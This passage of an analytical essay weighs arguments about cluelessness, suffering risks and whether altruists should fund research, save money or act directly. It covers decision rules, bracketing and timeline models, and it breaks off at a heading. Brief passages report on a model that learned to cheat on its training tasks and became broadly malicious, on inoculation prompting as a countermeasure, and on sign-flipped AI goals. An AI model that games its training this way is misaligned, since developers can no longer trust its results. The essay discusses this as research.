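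The indices don't fully solve the problems Vinding finds in the maximality rule. They use only the two ends of a range, so a single mildly opposing value can no longer block a judgment, but an extreme one can outweigh all the others. Suppose a hundred distributions give an action a value of +1 and one gives it −100. D is then −99/101, or about −0.98, which is close to complete rejection even though all but one of the distributions favor the action. Vinding suggests that a better index might account for how the distributions are spread across the range, or how plausible each one is, but he leaves this to later research.

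This matters for s-risks because the bad end of the range may be extremely bad. In the earlier example with three futures, an action was ten times as likely to lead to the good future as to the terrible one. If the terrible future could be anywhere from 1 to 50 units worse than the middling one, the action's expected value ranges from +0.09 to −0.40, and D is about −0.63. Comparing by degree does give an answer here, but the answer is not to take the action, even though it would usually help.

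CD's scores can also change abruptly. The campaign with the safeguard is better than the campaign without it under every distribution, so Vinding counts it as fully better. If the safeguard were very slightly harmful under one distribution in the middle of the range, unanimity would be lost and the formula would apply. The preference for the safeguard would then fall from 1 to 5/90, or about 0.06, which is similar to the abrupt change Vinding objects to. He mentions using the formula alone, but that would give the safeguard a score of only 0.06 even if it helped under every distribution.

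### Betting on research and flexible resources

Vinding wants people to bet on the best-justified strategies in proportion to how well justified they are, and to revise their bets as they learn. For this, it is enough that some strategies are noticeably better than others, even if not all strategies can be ranked.

He puts research first. People could improve their beliefs about the world, their methods for handling unawareness, their list of possible interventions and their rules for making decisions. He expects progress because few people have worked on these questions for long, and because future AI systems may help. Early findings are more useful because they can inform more decisions, some of them irreversible.

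Vinding's other main candidate is flexible resources, chiefly money and people willing and able to use it well. Money pays for better estimates, which help people decide how to spend the rest. Neither research nor building up resources depends on a detailed story about which intervention will work. Vinding adds that discoveries about whether an action helps or harms seem to have overturned the case for specific large interventions more often than the case for research or saving. He is more hesitant about high-footprint capacity, whose effects he finds harder to foresee and control.

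If the research identifies promising interventions, he would support those too. His tentative examples include making AI systems robustly cooperative and strengthening institutions for peaceful bargaining between powerful actors with different values.

Vinding's essay doesn't assign a numerical range to research, saving or any other form of capacity, so neither index can score them. The scores for research in the table above come from invented numbers. Vinding supports capacity building with an informal judgment that the reasons for it are stronger than the reasons against it. He says that people will rarely need an explicit measure and that the important change is to stop treating everything short of unanimity as a tie.

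The indices do show what this judgment would have to establish. Suppose the intended benefit of a project is *d*, and its off-target effects range from *m* − *h* to *m* + *h*. If the total range includes zero,

D = (*d* + *m*) / *h*

If the off-target effects are centred on zero, *m* is zero and any intended benefit makes D positive. But if *d* is 20, *h* is 2,000 and the off-target effects lean towards harm by 21 units, about 1 percent of *h*, D becomes negative. When off-target effects are this large, making the case for capacity requires a very accurate estimate of which way they lean.

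Vinding also prefers to compare long-term strategies rather than single actions, because many actions that push in the same direction may add up to a detectable difference. This helps only if the intended effects grow faster than the side effects. If a hundred small projects have a hundred times the benefit and a hundred times the range of side effects, D is the same as for one project.

DiGiovanni's example about crunch time is a harder case for the index. The group would otherwise back a regulation worth −40 or +60, and studying leads it to a project worth +10 either way. Both midpoints are 10, so CD is zero and there is still no reason to study. If the regulation were worth −50 or +50 instead, CD would favour studying by 10/50, or 0.2. So whether thinking more is better depends on the option it replaces, and Vinding's approach can't guarantee that it is better.

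He answers more directly DiGiovanni's warning that people shouldn't imagine their future selves as perfect extensions of their present ones. He says that the case for capacity building needs only a fairly high degree of continuity, and that there is decent psychological evidence on whether people have it.

Another argument for graded comparison applies to people who can't decide between the maximality rule and a graded one. If they give some weight to each, and the maximality rule doesn't rank research above or below doing nothing, the graded rule settles the choice. Vinding points out that the maximality rule itself would permit this choice. But the same reasoning would let any rule that always ranks the options settle the choice, however bad the rule, so the argument is useful only to someone who already finds graded comparison fairly plausible.

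### Changing the background

Clifton objects that adding the same background consequences to both options can flip the sign of CD. Vinding replies with an example of how this happens. It has four probability distributions, two options A and B, and a background Z that occurs under either option.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
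| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

Each option has a half-width of 1, both with and without the background. Without the background, CD(A, B) = (0 + 1)/2 = +0.5, which favours A. With it, CD(A, B) = (−1 − 0)/2 = −0.5, which favours B. Yet the background does not change the difference between A and B under any of the four distributions.

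CD violates a principle that philosophers call independence. For an impartial altruist, the background includes everything in the universe that neither option affects. The choice between two research projects could therefore depend on how much suffering there is in galaxies that nobody on Earth will ever influence.

Vinding makes three replies. First, the reversal can happen only where neither option is better under every distribution, so it never contradicts a verdict of the maximality rule. Second, it may reflect a real disagreement about what we are comparing, because if we care about our expectations for the total outcome, the background can affect those expectations differently for A and B. Third, even if the reversal is a flaw, he thinks it may be a smaller one than indifference in the torture example, and other graded rules may avoid it.

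Clifton is right about CD, because an altruist is choosing what to change, and galaxies beyond anyone's reach are not part of that choice. But the objection doesn't affect D as long as an action's value means the difference it makes compared with doing nothing, because the background then cancels out.

Clifton suggests taking the midpoint of the differences between two options instead of the difference between their midpoints. In the example, A is better than B by 1, −1, −1 and 1 under the four distributions, so the midpoint is zero and neither is preferred, with or without the background. However, this rule can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose there are three distributions, under which A is worth 1, 1 and −2, B is worth −1, 2 and −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The differences between A and B are 2, −1 and −1, with a midpoint of 0.5, so A is better than B. By the same calculation, B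 is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than A. Clifton isn't sure that graded preferences have to avoid such cycles, but whichever option a donor chose, one of the other two would be better under this rule.

### Degrees that are too vague to use

DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the criticism of the maximality rule, but thinks degrees of betterness may be just as indeterminate as the verdicts they are meant to replace. When comparing any two real options by their total consequences, DiGiovanni sees no reason to think that the upper end of the range is further from zero than the lower end.

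If we know only that the lower end for a research programme is between −100 and −10 and the upper end is between +10 and +100, D could be anything from −0.82 to +0.82, and the programme is no easier to judge than before. If instead the lower end is between −30 and −10 and the upper end is between +50 and +70, D is between 0.25 and 0.75, which is still vague but clearly positive. Vinding's argument requires real capacity building to resemble the second case, but DiGiovanni thinks it resembles the first. Clifton agrees with DiGiovanni, calling the boundaries of our representors "hopelessly fuzzy" in practice.

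Vinding accepts that D will sometimes be too close to zero to use, but expects this to happen in fewer cases than the maximality rule leaves undecided. He also says that a small improvement still shifts a vague estimate upwards, even if it doesn't settle the comparison. That is true, but a donor who can't tell whether an estimate is above or below zero gains little from knowing that it has risen slightly.

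He thinks research and saving score above zero mainly because he finds the arguments for them stronger than the arguments against. He adds that unawareness affects them differently from other strategies, because much of their value comes from letting people act on considerations nobody has thought of yet. If someone finds a flaw in today's theory, a fund can change what it pays for, while a campaign designed around that theory may fail.

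DiGiovanni replies that this doesn't help if off-target effects dominate the total. The fund may let its managers respond to a new discovery but also influence, through some unrelated route, which AI company builds the decisive system. Vinding's point about flexibility is about the intended benefit, *d*, while DiGiovanni's objection is about *m* and *h*. Vinding answers that large, uncertain side effects should weaken the case for a strategy, not eliminate it. This follows from his formula if the side effects have no known lean, but DiGiovanni denies that we may treat an unknown lean as zero.

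Vinding also suggests comparing the best-supported strategy with the one that seems worst. He doesn't name the worst one because he suspects it is better not to go into details. The expected difference between the two should be larger than the difference between either one and doing nothing, so it is more likely to be clear despite the vagueness. If he is right, DiGiovanni's claim that every pair of actions is incomparable is false. But hardly any donor is choosing between careful research and the worst strategy. A donor deciding whether to fund research or keep the money would still need a reason to think funding research is better.

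Some people find it hard to believe that cluelessness could extend this far. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals benefit from many of the same means, such as knowledge and resources. If learning is useful for almost any goal, it seems odd that an altruist has no reason to learn. Instrumental convergence explains why learning helps people pursue their aims, but it is less informative about whether an altruist's effort to learn will have side effects that outweigh this benefit. Still, it gives DiGiovanni some reason to say what those side effects are.

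### The Cluelessness Critiques Competition

DiGiovanni had restated the argument to attract direct criticism, and the Effective Altruism Forum's competition offered prizes for it. According to *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition*, entrants could attack a premise or the inference, or accept the argument and say what an altruist should do anyway. The grant-maker Macroscopic Ventures funded the prizes, including up to $50,000 for a critique that gave an impartial altruist real grounds to reject the conclusion, or for an original and equally promising solution.

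Aldred and Tremlett report that, of the 76 essays, Elliott Thornley's won first place and $2,500. Vinding and a writer called Impartial Partially shared second place and received $1,500 each. Vinding entered under the pseudonym "unsharp" because he had dealt with all the judges before and thought blind review would be fairer. Impartial Partially defended a version of bracketing, which means basing decisions on the consequences we aren't clueless about.

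The judges did not award the large prize. They saw some promise in the winning essays, but their minds had "not been significantly changed". Mogensen praised Vinding's objections to the maximality rule but was unsure how to understand graded comparison in general. Whether to prefer A to B seems to be a yes-or-no question, unless we accept that statements can be partly true. Clifton found graded preferences novel and said the essay had prompted thoughts of looking harder for cases where such a rule would give a verdict.

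The judges had ties to the argument, so their decision is not an independent verdict on it. DiGiovanni wrote it, Clifton had collaborated on related work and was the funder's grants director, and it builds partly on Mogensen's earlier work. One of the organisers said they had tried and failed to recruit other experts. Still, these judges knew the argument unusually well, and they gave two of the top three prizes to essays that attacked it directly. The outcome does show that none of the 76 entrants found an objection that the argument's best-informed defenders regarded as decisive.

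### Thornley's coin

Thornley grants imprecise beliefs and even the requirement of unanimity. In the argument's opening example, someone is so clueless about a proposition that its probability could be anything from below 1 percent to above 99 percent. The person has three options. The first saves 100 lives if the proposition is true, the second saves 100 lives if it is false, and the third saves one life for certain.

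The maximality rule permits saving the one life, since each bet does worse than that under some distribution. This is an extreme case of the drawback Mogensen acknowledged, because at any probability at least one of the bets is far better than saving the one life. Thornley thinks choosing the single life would plainly be wrong.

Now give the person a fair coin, to bet on truth if it lands heads and on falsehood if it lands tails. If *p* is the probability that the proposition is true, the expected number of lives saved is

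0.5 × 100*p* + 0.5 × 100(1 − *p*) = 50

This is 50 whatever *p* is, so tossing the coin is better than saving one life under every distribution. Thornley calls an action that leaves the choice to a lottery, like tossing the coin, a mixed action. By a known theorem, under standard conditions, if an option isn't the best under any distribution, then some mixed action is better than it under every distribution. If there are any such options in real life, DiGiovanni is wrong to conclude that we can never prefer one action to another.

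By contrast, if an option is better than all the others under at least one distribution, no alternative can beat it under every distribution. Thornley therefore recommends choosing such an option. In practice, people could consider what probabilities they would give if forced to name exact numbers, and then maximise expected value, which is close to how clueless altruists made decisions in the first place.

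Finding real options to rule out is harder than it first appeared. Thornley proposed ruling out a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, because reflection could hardly show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that all three amounts could be equally good, so this doesn't show that $5 is worse than either of the others. Thornley conceded that the test fails and that the question is instead whether the donation could be best or tied for best among all available actions. Thornley still thinks it couldn't be, but that question is much harder to answer.

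Clifton has three other doubts. Being the best under one distribution is very weak support for an option, because the same option may be terrible under another. There are so many possible actions that we may be unable to tell which ones are best under at least one distribution. And it seems odd to prefer a coin toss between two actions to a third action when we don't prefer either of the two to the third, since the preference will disappear as soon as the coin lands.

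Thornley's argument permits capacity building but does not give it priority. Suppose the person can study the proposition before betting, and the study identifies the truth with probability *q*. Studying first and following the result saves 100*q* lives in expectation, whatever *p* is. If *q* is 0.7, that is 70 lives. This is more than the coin toss saves under every distribution, and more than either immediate bet saves when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. Research that is more reliable than a coin toss and has no side effects is therefore the best option under at least one distribution, so Thornley's rule permits it.

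The rule also permits betting at once, because that is the best option when *p* is 0.99. And it may not permit building capacity if the benefit is certain but modest. If saving money were sure to be worth 40 lives however the altruist later used it, tossing the coin would be better under every distribution. A donor who wants a reason to choose research over immediate action has to add something to Thornley's argument, such as a best guess about *p*. If that guess is 0.5, the donor should pay for the study, and if it is 0.9, the donor should bet straight away.

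## The case for acting directly instead

One reason to spend money on interventions now is that real opportunities may expire, whereas the bet in Thornley's example stays on offer however long the donor's study takes. If the events that decide how much suffering the future contains are only a few years away, someone who spends those years preparing may finish too late to act. Another reason is that we can foresee some effects of present-day work, such as moving hens out of cages, much better than we can foresee what a training programme will do to the far future.

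The first reason implies that people who worry about s-risks should start reducing them at once, while the second implies that they should work on something else.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose a unit of money spent on direct work produces one unit of useful work today. The same money spent on training produces *k* units, but only after *L* years. Meanwhile, the chance to act may close, because of a lock-in event or for some other reason, at a constant yearly rate *h*. The probability that it is still open after *L* years is exp(−*hL*), so

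Return on training = *k* × exp(−*hL*)

Training is better than direct work if its return is above 1. With *k* = 3 and *L* = 5, the return is 1.8 when *h* is 0.1 and 0.67 when *h* is 0.3. In the second case, the trainees have only a 22 percent chance of being ready in time, and tripling the work doesn't make up for that.

| Years until training pays off (*k* = 3) | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.3 |
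|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

The longest delay worth accepting is ln(*k*)/*h*, which is 11 years when *h* is 0.1 and 3.7 years when it is 0.3. Doubling the training's productivity raises the second figure only to 6 years. So if time is short, the kind of capacity people build matters a great deal. Training that takes only a year, as Bergal thinks it often can, would be worthwhile at every hazard rate in the table. A programme for schoolchildren might take ten years, and would barely be worthwhile even at the lowest rate.

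Nobody knows *h*, and this uncertainty slightly strengthens the case for training. If *h* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the average return is 1.24, compared with 1.10 if *h* is certain to be 0.2. Most of the return comes from futures with plenty of time, so a donor can think the trainees will probably be too late and still be right to train them.

The model assumes that a unit of direct work does some good. For s-risks this is exactly what is in dispute.

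### How much time there is

In *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on global priorities research*, a 2021 interview with the Sentience Institute, Baumann explained his emphasis on capacity building by saying that his organisation was "not so much focused on having impact now or in the next year". He said this more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, when people who expected decades of warning could accept a long *L*.

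Forecasts in late 2026 leave less time, though they vary widely. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. Many people inside the industry lean towards earlier dates. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research, and the think tank IFP reads the letter as implying that the companies are close to fully automating that research.

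Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares what would be worth doing if full automation of AI research arrived by 2027, 2035 or 2045. If the date is 2027, outreach to school and university students looks much less valuable, and so does backing politicians for junior offices that might lead to influential ones. Detailed plans that use existing techniques look best in that case.

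A five-year training programme that starts at the end of 2026 finishes at the end of 2031, in time for the two later dates but not for the first. If automation ends the chance to act, and *p* is the probability that it arrives by 2027, the programme's return is 3(1 − *p*) times that of direct work, so the programme is better when *p* is below two thirds. Someone can therefore take the 2027 date seriously and still have good reason to train people for 2035.

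Forethought thinks that researchers who can already do useful work on preventing an AI takeover should probably focus on short timelines, because talent would then be the main constraint. Funders, by contrast, have more influence if automation is closer to ten years away, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to start organisations and train staff. These are rough judgments about AI takeover, and they depend partly on how good the future would be without one. Someone trying to prevent astronomical suffering would value that future differently, but would face the same shortage of people who can start immediately.

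### Research by AI

Shorter timelines give trained people less time to be useful. AI systems may reduce that time further by learning to do the same work. A student who begins a five-year course in AI bargaining might graduate before any lock-in event and find that a program does the research better and more cheaply. In the model, *k* would then be low even though there was still a chance to act.

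Money could become more useful for the same reason. Forethought points out that once an AI can do a particular job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without finding and recruiting them. If the cost of research halves every year, money saved for two years buys four times as much research. At a hazard of 0.3, the expected return is still 2.2. A person trained over the same two years would need to become at least four times as productive to match the saved money.

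This argument holds only for progress that would happen anyway. A commenter on Vinding's essay noted that we can't justify waiting for a cheaper technology if today's expensive work helps create it. AI companies have strong reasons to build good research engineers, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) expected them to neglect assistants that help with conceptual and strategic questions. It considered making such assistants the subject of its experiments in 2025, hoping to use human-level AI assistants for its own research later. If CLR is right, somebody has to do some of this work now for AI to help much with those questions later.

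The timing of the AI researchers' arrival also matters. If they are available for several years before any lock-in event, a well-funded group could use them to settle questions that its present staff could not. If automation leads to much more powerful systems within months, the group may have little time to commission research, check it and act on it. Forethought expects a slower transition if automation comes later, so saving money to hire AI researchers is a better bet if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027.

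### Opportunities nobody knows how to use

Vinding accepts that some opportunities may disappear while people prepare for them. He still tentatively favours improving our estimates and building flexible resources, because we are deeply uncertain what those opportunities are and how to use them, and without that knowledge even a very large one is worth little.

The model can include this reply. Suppose a unit of direct work today does *a* units of good, and a unit of better-informed work later does *b*. Training is better if

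*k* × exp(−*hL*) × *b* > *a*

With *k* = 3, *L* = 5 and *h* = 0.3, this requires *b* to be at least 1.5 times *a*. That would be hard to achieve for a cage-free egg campaign, which people already know how to run. It is much easier if *a* is close to zero because nobody can tell whether the intervention helps or harms. A short deadline is a reason to act now only if people have something worth doing before it.

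But Vinding's reply also depends on *b* being clearly positive. If five more years of study leave people as unsure as they are today, *b* will be close to zero as well, and neither option will be worth much. Short timelines make this more likely, since they leave less time to learn.

He adds that the most urgent opportunity might be a chance to build capacity. For example, a new AI institute might hire its first ten researchers this year and set its priorities for a decade. Placing someone there would be capacity building, but in five years it would be too late to influence those priorities. Urgency is therefore a reason to do whatever can't be done later, whether that is an intervention or a form of preparation.

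### Basing the choice on what one can judge

The second case for acting directly applies even if there is plenty of time. If, as DiGiovanni concludes, we can't compare the total consequences of any two actions, perhaps we could still act on the consequences we *can* compare. Clifton, who has since moved into animal welfare grantmaking, has the intuition that being clueless about the far future doesn't cancel the obligation to help people we know how to help.

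In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turn this intuition into a decision rule. They use a simplified version of Mogensen's choice between malaria nets and granting a sick child's wish, with three beneficiaries: a child at risk of malaria, a child hoping for a wish, and future generations. In this version, the future goes badly if resources run out.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child hoping for a wish | Future if resources run out | Future if they don't |
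|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose resources run out with probability 0.3 if the donor grants the wish. Because the nets' effect on population is unclear, the probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if the donor buys them. The expected value of the wish is 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6, while that of the nets is between −60 and +30. Under the maximality rule, the donor has no reason to prefer either.

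Yet the nets are clearly better for the two children together, by 10 to 1. The comparison becomes indeterminate only when the donor also counts future generations, so bracketing sets them aside and recommends the nets. More exactly, the donor identifies every group of beneficiaries for which one option is better and to which no one else can be added without making the comparison indeterminate. If the same option is better for all such groups, the donor should choose it.

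The result of this example is sensitive to the probabilities used. In the paper, the probability of running out of resources after buying nets starts at 0.3 instead of 0.2. The wish is then at least as good as the nets for future generations under every distribution, and better under most. Future generations and the child hoping for a wish now form a second group, which favours the wish. Because the two groups disagree, the rule makes no recommendation with the paper's own figures, although Kollin and colleagues report that it recommends the nets.

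They prefer this "top-down" version of the rule to a "bottom-up" one, which first sets aside every individual for whom the comparison is indeterminate and then adds up the rest. The bottom-up version can choose an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose nobody has any idea whether some claim is true:

| Option | If the claim is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cal 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cal 10 |
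| B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cal 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cal 0 |

B does 20 units of good either way, while A does only 11. But it is indeterminate which option is better for Ben or for Cal, so only Ann counts in the bottom-up version, which selects A. The top-down version selects B because B is better for the three of them together.

### Why bracketing tends to favour near-term welfare

Suppose we are choosing between a campaign to get hens out of cages and a fellowship for s-risk researchers. We have a fair idea of how the campaign will affect the hens. The fellowship is meant to help beings in the far future, and if DiGiovanni is right, we can't say whether it is good or bad for them. Bracketing sets aside those effects, along with any the campaign might have on the far future. The remaining effects favor the campaign, which gives some hens better lives, over the fellowship, which gives some researchers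 an enjoyable summer.

Direct work on s-risks does no better than the fellowship. Kollin and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Simon Friederich, argue that attempts to influence a lock-in event can easily backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Even if we knew which locked-in futures were good, we might not know which actions would lead to them.

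Bracketing could still support some capacity building, such as a programme that trains people to improve conditions on farms, because the animals that benefit may be alive within a few years. Donors who use bracketing must also consider side effects. For example, a donor who saves lives must consider whether the people saved will eat more meat, if the effect on farmed animals can be judged.

Short timelines could also bring some AI work back into consideration. If advanced AI might kill the recipients of malaria nets within a decade, work that prevents this would help people alive today. DiGiovanni replies that one must still show that a particular intervention reduces the risk in expectation and does more for those people than the best animal welfare work does for animals. This would be especially hard to show for s-risk capacity building, since most of the suffering it aims to prevent would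 occur much later.

### Dividing up the effects

What bracketing recommends depends on who or what counts as a beneficiary. Suppose we count individual people. Almost any action changes who meets whom and when they have children, so buying the nets will lead to a different set of future people than granting the wish. If we add to the two children everyone who will live happily only if the donor buys nets, the resulting group is better off with the nets. If we instead add everyone who will live happily only if the donor grants the wish, the resulting group can be better off with the wish. Bracketing gives no recommendation because different groups favour different actions.

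Clifton thinks the rule works better if the beneficiaries are regions of space and time. A given patch of the Earth in the year 3000 might contain a happy person after either donation, and we have no idea which donation makes this more likely, so the rule lets us set the whole patch aside instead of using its possible inhabitants to build rival groups. But as Clifton concedes, patches of space don't seem to matter morally the way people, or perhaps their experiences, do.

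This problem also affected the essay on bottom-up bracketing that shared second place in the cluelessness competition. According to Aldred and Tremlett, DiGiovanni became more favourable to the bottom-up version after reading the essay's argument that our reasons to help come from individuals. But DiGiovanni doubted that the best-motivated versions of bracketing would guide action, because malaria nets seem good for some far-future people and bad for others. Mogensen questioned how the essay identified people across outcomes. If we invent a name for whoever would be well off under one option, that person is bound to be worse off under the other.

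Near-term work can have the same difficulty. Clifton gives the example of persuading people to eat fewer animal products. This spares farmed animals, but it may increase wild animal suffering if farms take up land where wild animals would otherwise live and suffer. The change in diet is better for groups built around the farmed animals and worse for groups built around the wild animals. If we are clueless about the combined effect on both, bracketing can't settle whether to promote the change.

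The objection is serious because the rule was supposed to avoid arbitrary choices. If the rule recommends buying nets when a donor counts regions but recommends nothing when the donor counts people, the donor needs a reason to count regions, and getting a recommendation isn't a good one. Bracketing does explain why many people feel confident about helping a child with malaria even after hearing every argument about the far future, but it doesn't yet show that this confidence is justified for impartial altruists.

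Bracketing's treatment of research is also unfinished. Kollin and colleagues extend the rule to a series of choices by comparing whole plans, but the extension fixes the relevant beneficiaries at the start. Suppose a year's study could reveal which donation is better for future generations. Those generations would then belong in the calculation, and the donor might choose differently. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not recommend such a study even when it seems plainly worthwhile. So bracketing gives donors a reason to help hens rather than fund a fellowship today, but it is a poor basis for concluding that research into what future generations need is worthless.

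### Doing some of both

Some work builds capacity and produces direct results at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) led work on "inoculation prompting", a way to prevent malicious personas, as part of its research on them. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, which makes the model less likely to behave badly when it isn't asked to. Anthropic found that the technique could stop a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks from becoming more broadly malicious. The project gave AI companies a technique they could use, and gave CLR experience and a reputation with those companies.

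CLR is also drafting proposals to make future AI systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the systems bargain that leave no party worse off than it would otherwise have been. Surrogate goals are one example. In 2026 CLR planned to turn the drafts into concrete requests to companies. But it has been studying when efforts to promote these methods might undermine them, so whether this work helps or harms remains uncertain.

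A group can also split its budget evenly between direct work and the five-year training programme. If automation comes by 2027 and ends the chance to act, the group gets 0.5 units of useful work. If automation comes later, it gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Training alone would produce 0 or 3, and direct work alone would produce 1 in either case. In this simple model, splitting the budget never has a higher expected value than both alternatives, because each unit of money achieves as much as the last. In practice, the first few projects are likely to be the best, and running them may teach the group what to train people for. Forethought notes that direct work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community that can take up other problems if there turns out to be more time.

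Combining direct work with research doesn't help with cluelessness, because pairing a modest research programme with a direct project whose effects might be very bad can make the combination harder to judge than the research alone. The best candidates for combined work are small projects that people can stop, and can learn from even if they fail.

### Putting off action forever

Each decision to wait can be sensible even if the whole series of them accomplishes nothing. Suppose a fund's usefulness grows by 50 percent a year, while each year brings a 20 percent chance that the opportunity to act will close. Waiting one more year multiplies the expected value by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the managers should wait. If nothing changes, the same reasoning applies every year after that. Spending the fund after 20 years has 38 times the expected value of spending it at the start, although there is only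 about a 1 percent chance that the opportunity will still be open. But managers who follow this reasoning every year never spend the fund, so their policy is worth nothing.

Real funds can't grow so fast forever, and their managers should start spending when growth no longer makes up for the risk of being too late. But researchers have no balance sheet they can check to see when they have reached that point. A movement could keep finding new considerations, judge each year that one more study would be worth the delay, and train new researchers mainly to carry out those studies. Its members could be busy and honest throughout, and from the outside it would look much like a movement about to make a breakthrough.

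As a precaution, groups that delay acting can say in advance what would make them start. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is trying to identify the conditions under which its work on personas and bargaining would be safe to put into practice, and it plans to watch for real-world developments that signal it is time to intervene. This is better than waiting to feel ready. But much of the research is private, so outsiders can't check whether the conditions are attainable, or whether CLR changes them when they are nearly met.

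A deadline would be easier to check. A fund could commit to spending half its money by 2030 on the best-supported intervention available, or on near-term animal welfare if no intervention has enough support. That would limit the delay, but it could force a bad choice just before better evidence arrived. The managers would also need to decide how much support is enough, because projects might never qualify under the maximality rule.

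## Whether more research would show which interventions help

A fund that waits to spend until some intervention has enough support is betting that research can provide that support. In the worked example, research was worth paying for only if it could tell whether an intervention helps or harms more reliably than chance. Nobody has measured how reliable s-risk research is, because its conclusions about the far future can't be checked. But researchers have publicly changed their minds several times, which gives some idea of what further research might do.

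### Three changes of mind

On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a reason to doubt the obvious strategy for people who want less suffering, which is to spread their values and hope that future AI systems will share them. His concern is near misses, in which an AI's goal is almost the intended one. In the most extreme case, an error flips the sign of the goal, and an AI built to minimise suffering maximises it instead.

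Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposed suffering could at best remove that millionth, whereas a flipped one would produce the maximum. If the probability of a flip is *f*, the expected suffering is *f* times the maximum, so building the AI to oppose suffering does more harm than good if *f* is above one in a million. Someone who wanted only to create happiness would have much less to fear, because a flipped AI could remove only the relatively small amount of happiness that would have existed anyway.

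He calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. He still thinks such concern is quite positive among people who can research these puzzles, and that wider public concern helps produce such people. He is less sure about trying to give an AI concern for suffering.

The same argument applies to AI alignment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2014) left open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering, but called AI safety and policy a very important field for altruists either way. In a later essay, he suggested that near-miss risk first rises and then falls as alignment research increases. Without any, AI would have goals unrelated to human values, and with perfect alignment it would have exactly the right ones, so neither case would be a near miss. More alignment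 research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the risk has already peaked. Tomasik thinks research aimed specifically at avoiding near misses would probably achieve more than increasing or decreasing alignment research overall.

DiGiovanni changed position more broadly. In 2023, DiGiovanni thought that s-risk work might escape cluelessness by influencing a lock-in event or equipping future people, and listed research into AI designs less prone to destructive conflict among the most robust approaches. Two years later, DiGiovanni argued that none of this was robust. The argument seems to have affected at least one person's career. A commenter on *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, who works on animal welfare, said they would have been "significantly likelier" to work on AI safety, with a focus on s-risks, if they hadn't read it.

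These episodes mostly changed a favourable or open verdict on an intervention to "unclear", and none changed a verdict from clearly good to clearly bad. Only the near-miss argument about alignment also identified a more promising alternative. In the worked example, research was valuable because it could give the funder a reason to go ahead. Learning that a verdict was overconfident can stop a funder from doing harm, but it has no value for a funder who was going to wait anyway.

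### What past reversals predict

DiGiovanni expects more reversals. In an *AMA* (question-and-answer session) on the Effective Altruism Forum, DiGiovanni argued that when a new consideration flips our verdict on an intervention, this is evidence that the first verdict wasn't robust, so our present verdicts may not be either. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of medieval altruists who cared about the long-term future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever considering the benefits of science.

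A participant called Ben thought recent history was evidence against this, because people had misjudged risks they already knew about. Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and by 2015 someone had told Ben that an AI safety organisation was doing harm by drawing attention to AI. Tomasik wrote in 2007 about people replacing beef with chicken. When Ben joined the effective altruism movement, its members often talked about finding new crucial considerations, but most of what they discuss now seems to be a more precise version of what they discussed in 2016.

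DiGiovanni replied that people may have understood these risks only coarsely, without knowing the specific ways their projects could backfire. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since we can say of almost any misjudged risk that people understood it too coarsely. Ben's evidence is also limited. Ben acknowledges that the discoveries may have slowed because the movement is bad at looking for them. Another participant suggested looking back a thousand years instead, to the alchemists who sought eternal life and discovered gunpowder.

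Vinding, by contrast, thinks the reversals count more against specific interventions than against research and saving. He also points out that the reversals came from research, often from modest amounts of it.

The near-miss argument fits this pattern, because Tomasik became more doubtful about specifying values in an AI but continued to favour research. DiGiovanni's change of mind does not, because it cast doubt on preparing future people as well as on direct interventions. There may also be fewer known objections to research because researchers have spent years looking for ways campaigns and technologies could backfire, and have less incentive to look for ways their own work could. Vinding's claim is plausible for research whose authors keep their options open, but a short list of reversals is weak support for it.

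A simple calculation shows how little the reversals reveal about the reliability of research. Suppose two studies of the same intervention each identify its sign correctly with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They disagree if exactly one of them is right, which has probability

2*q*(1 − *q*)

The studies would disagree 50 percent of the time if research is no better than a coin toss, and 42 percent of the time if *q* is 0.7. In the worked example, research was worth nothing in the first case and 20 units in the second, yet both would produce frequent reversals. If *q* were 0.3, so that research misled people more often than not, the studies would again disagree 42 percent of the time.

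### Three simulations

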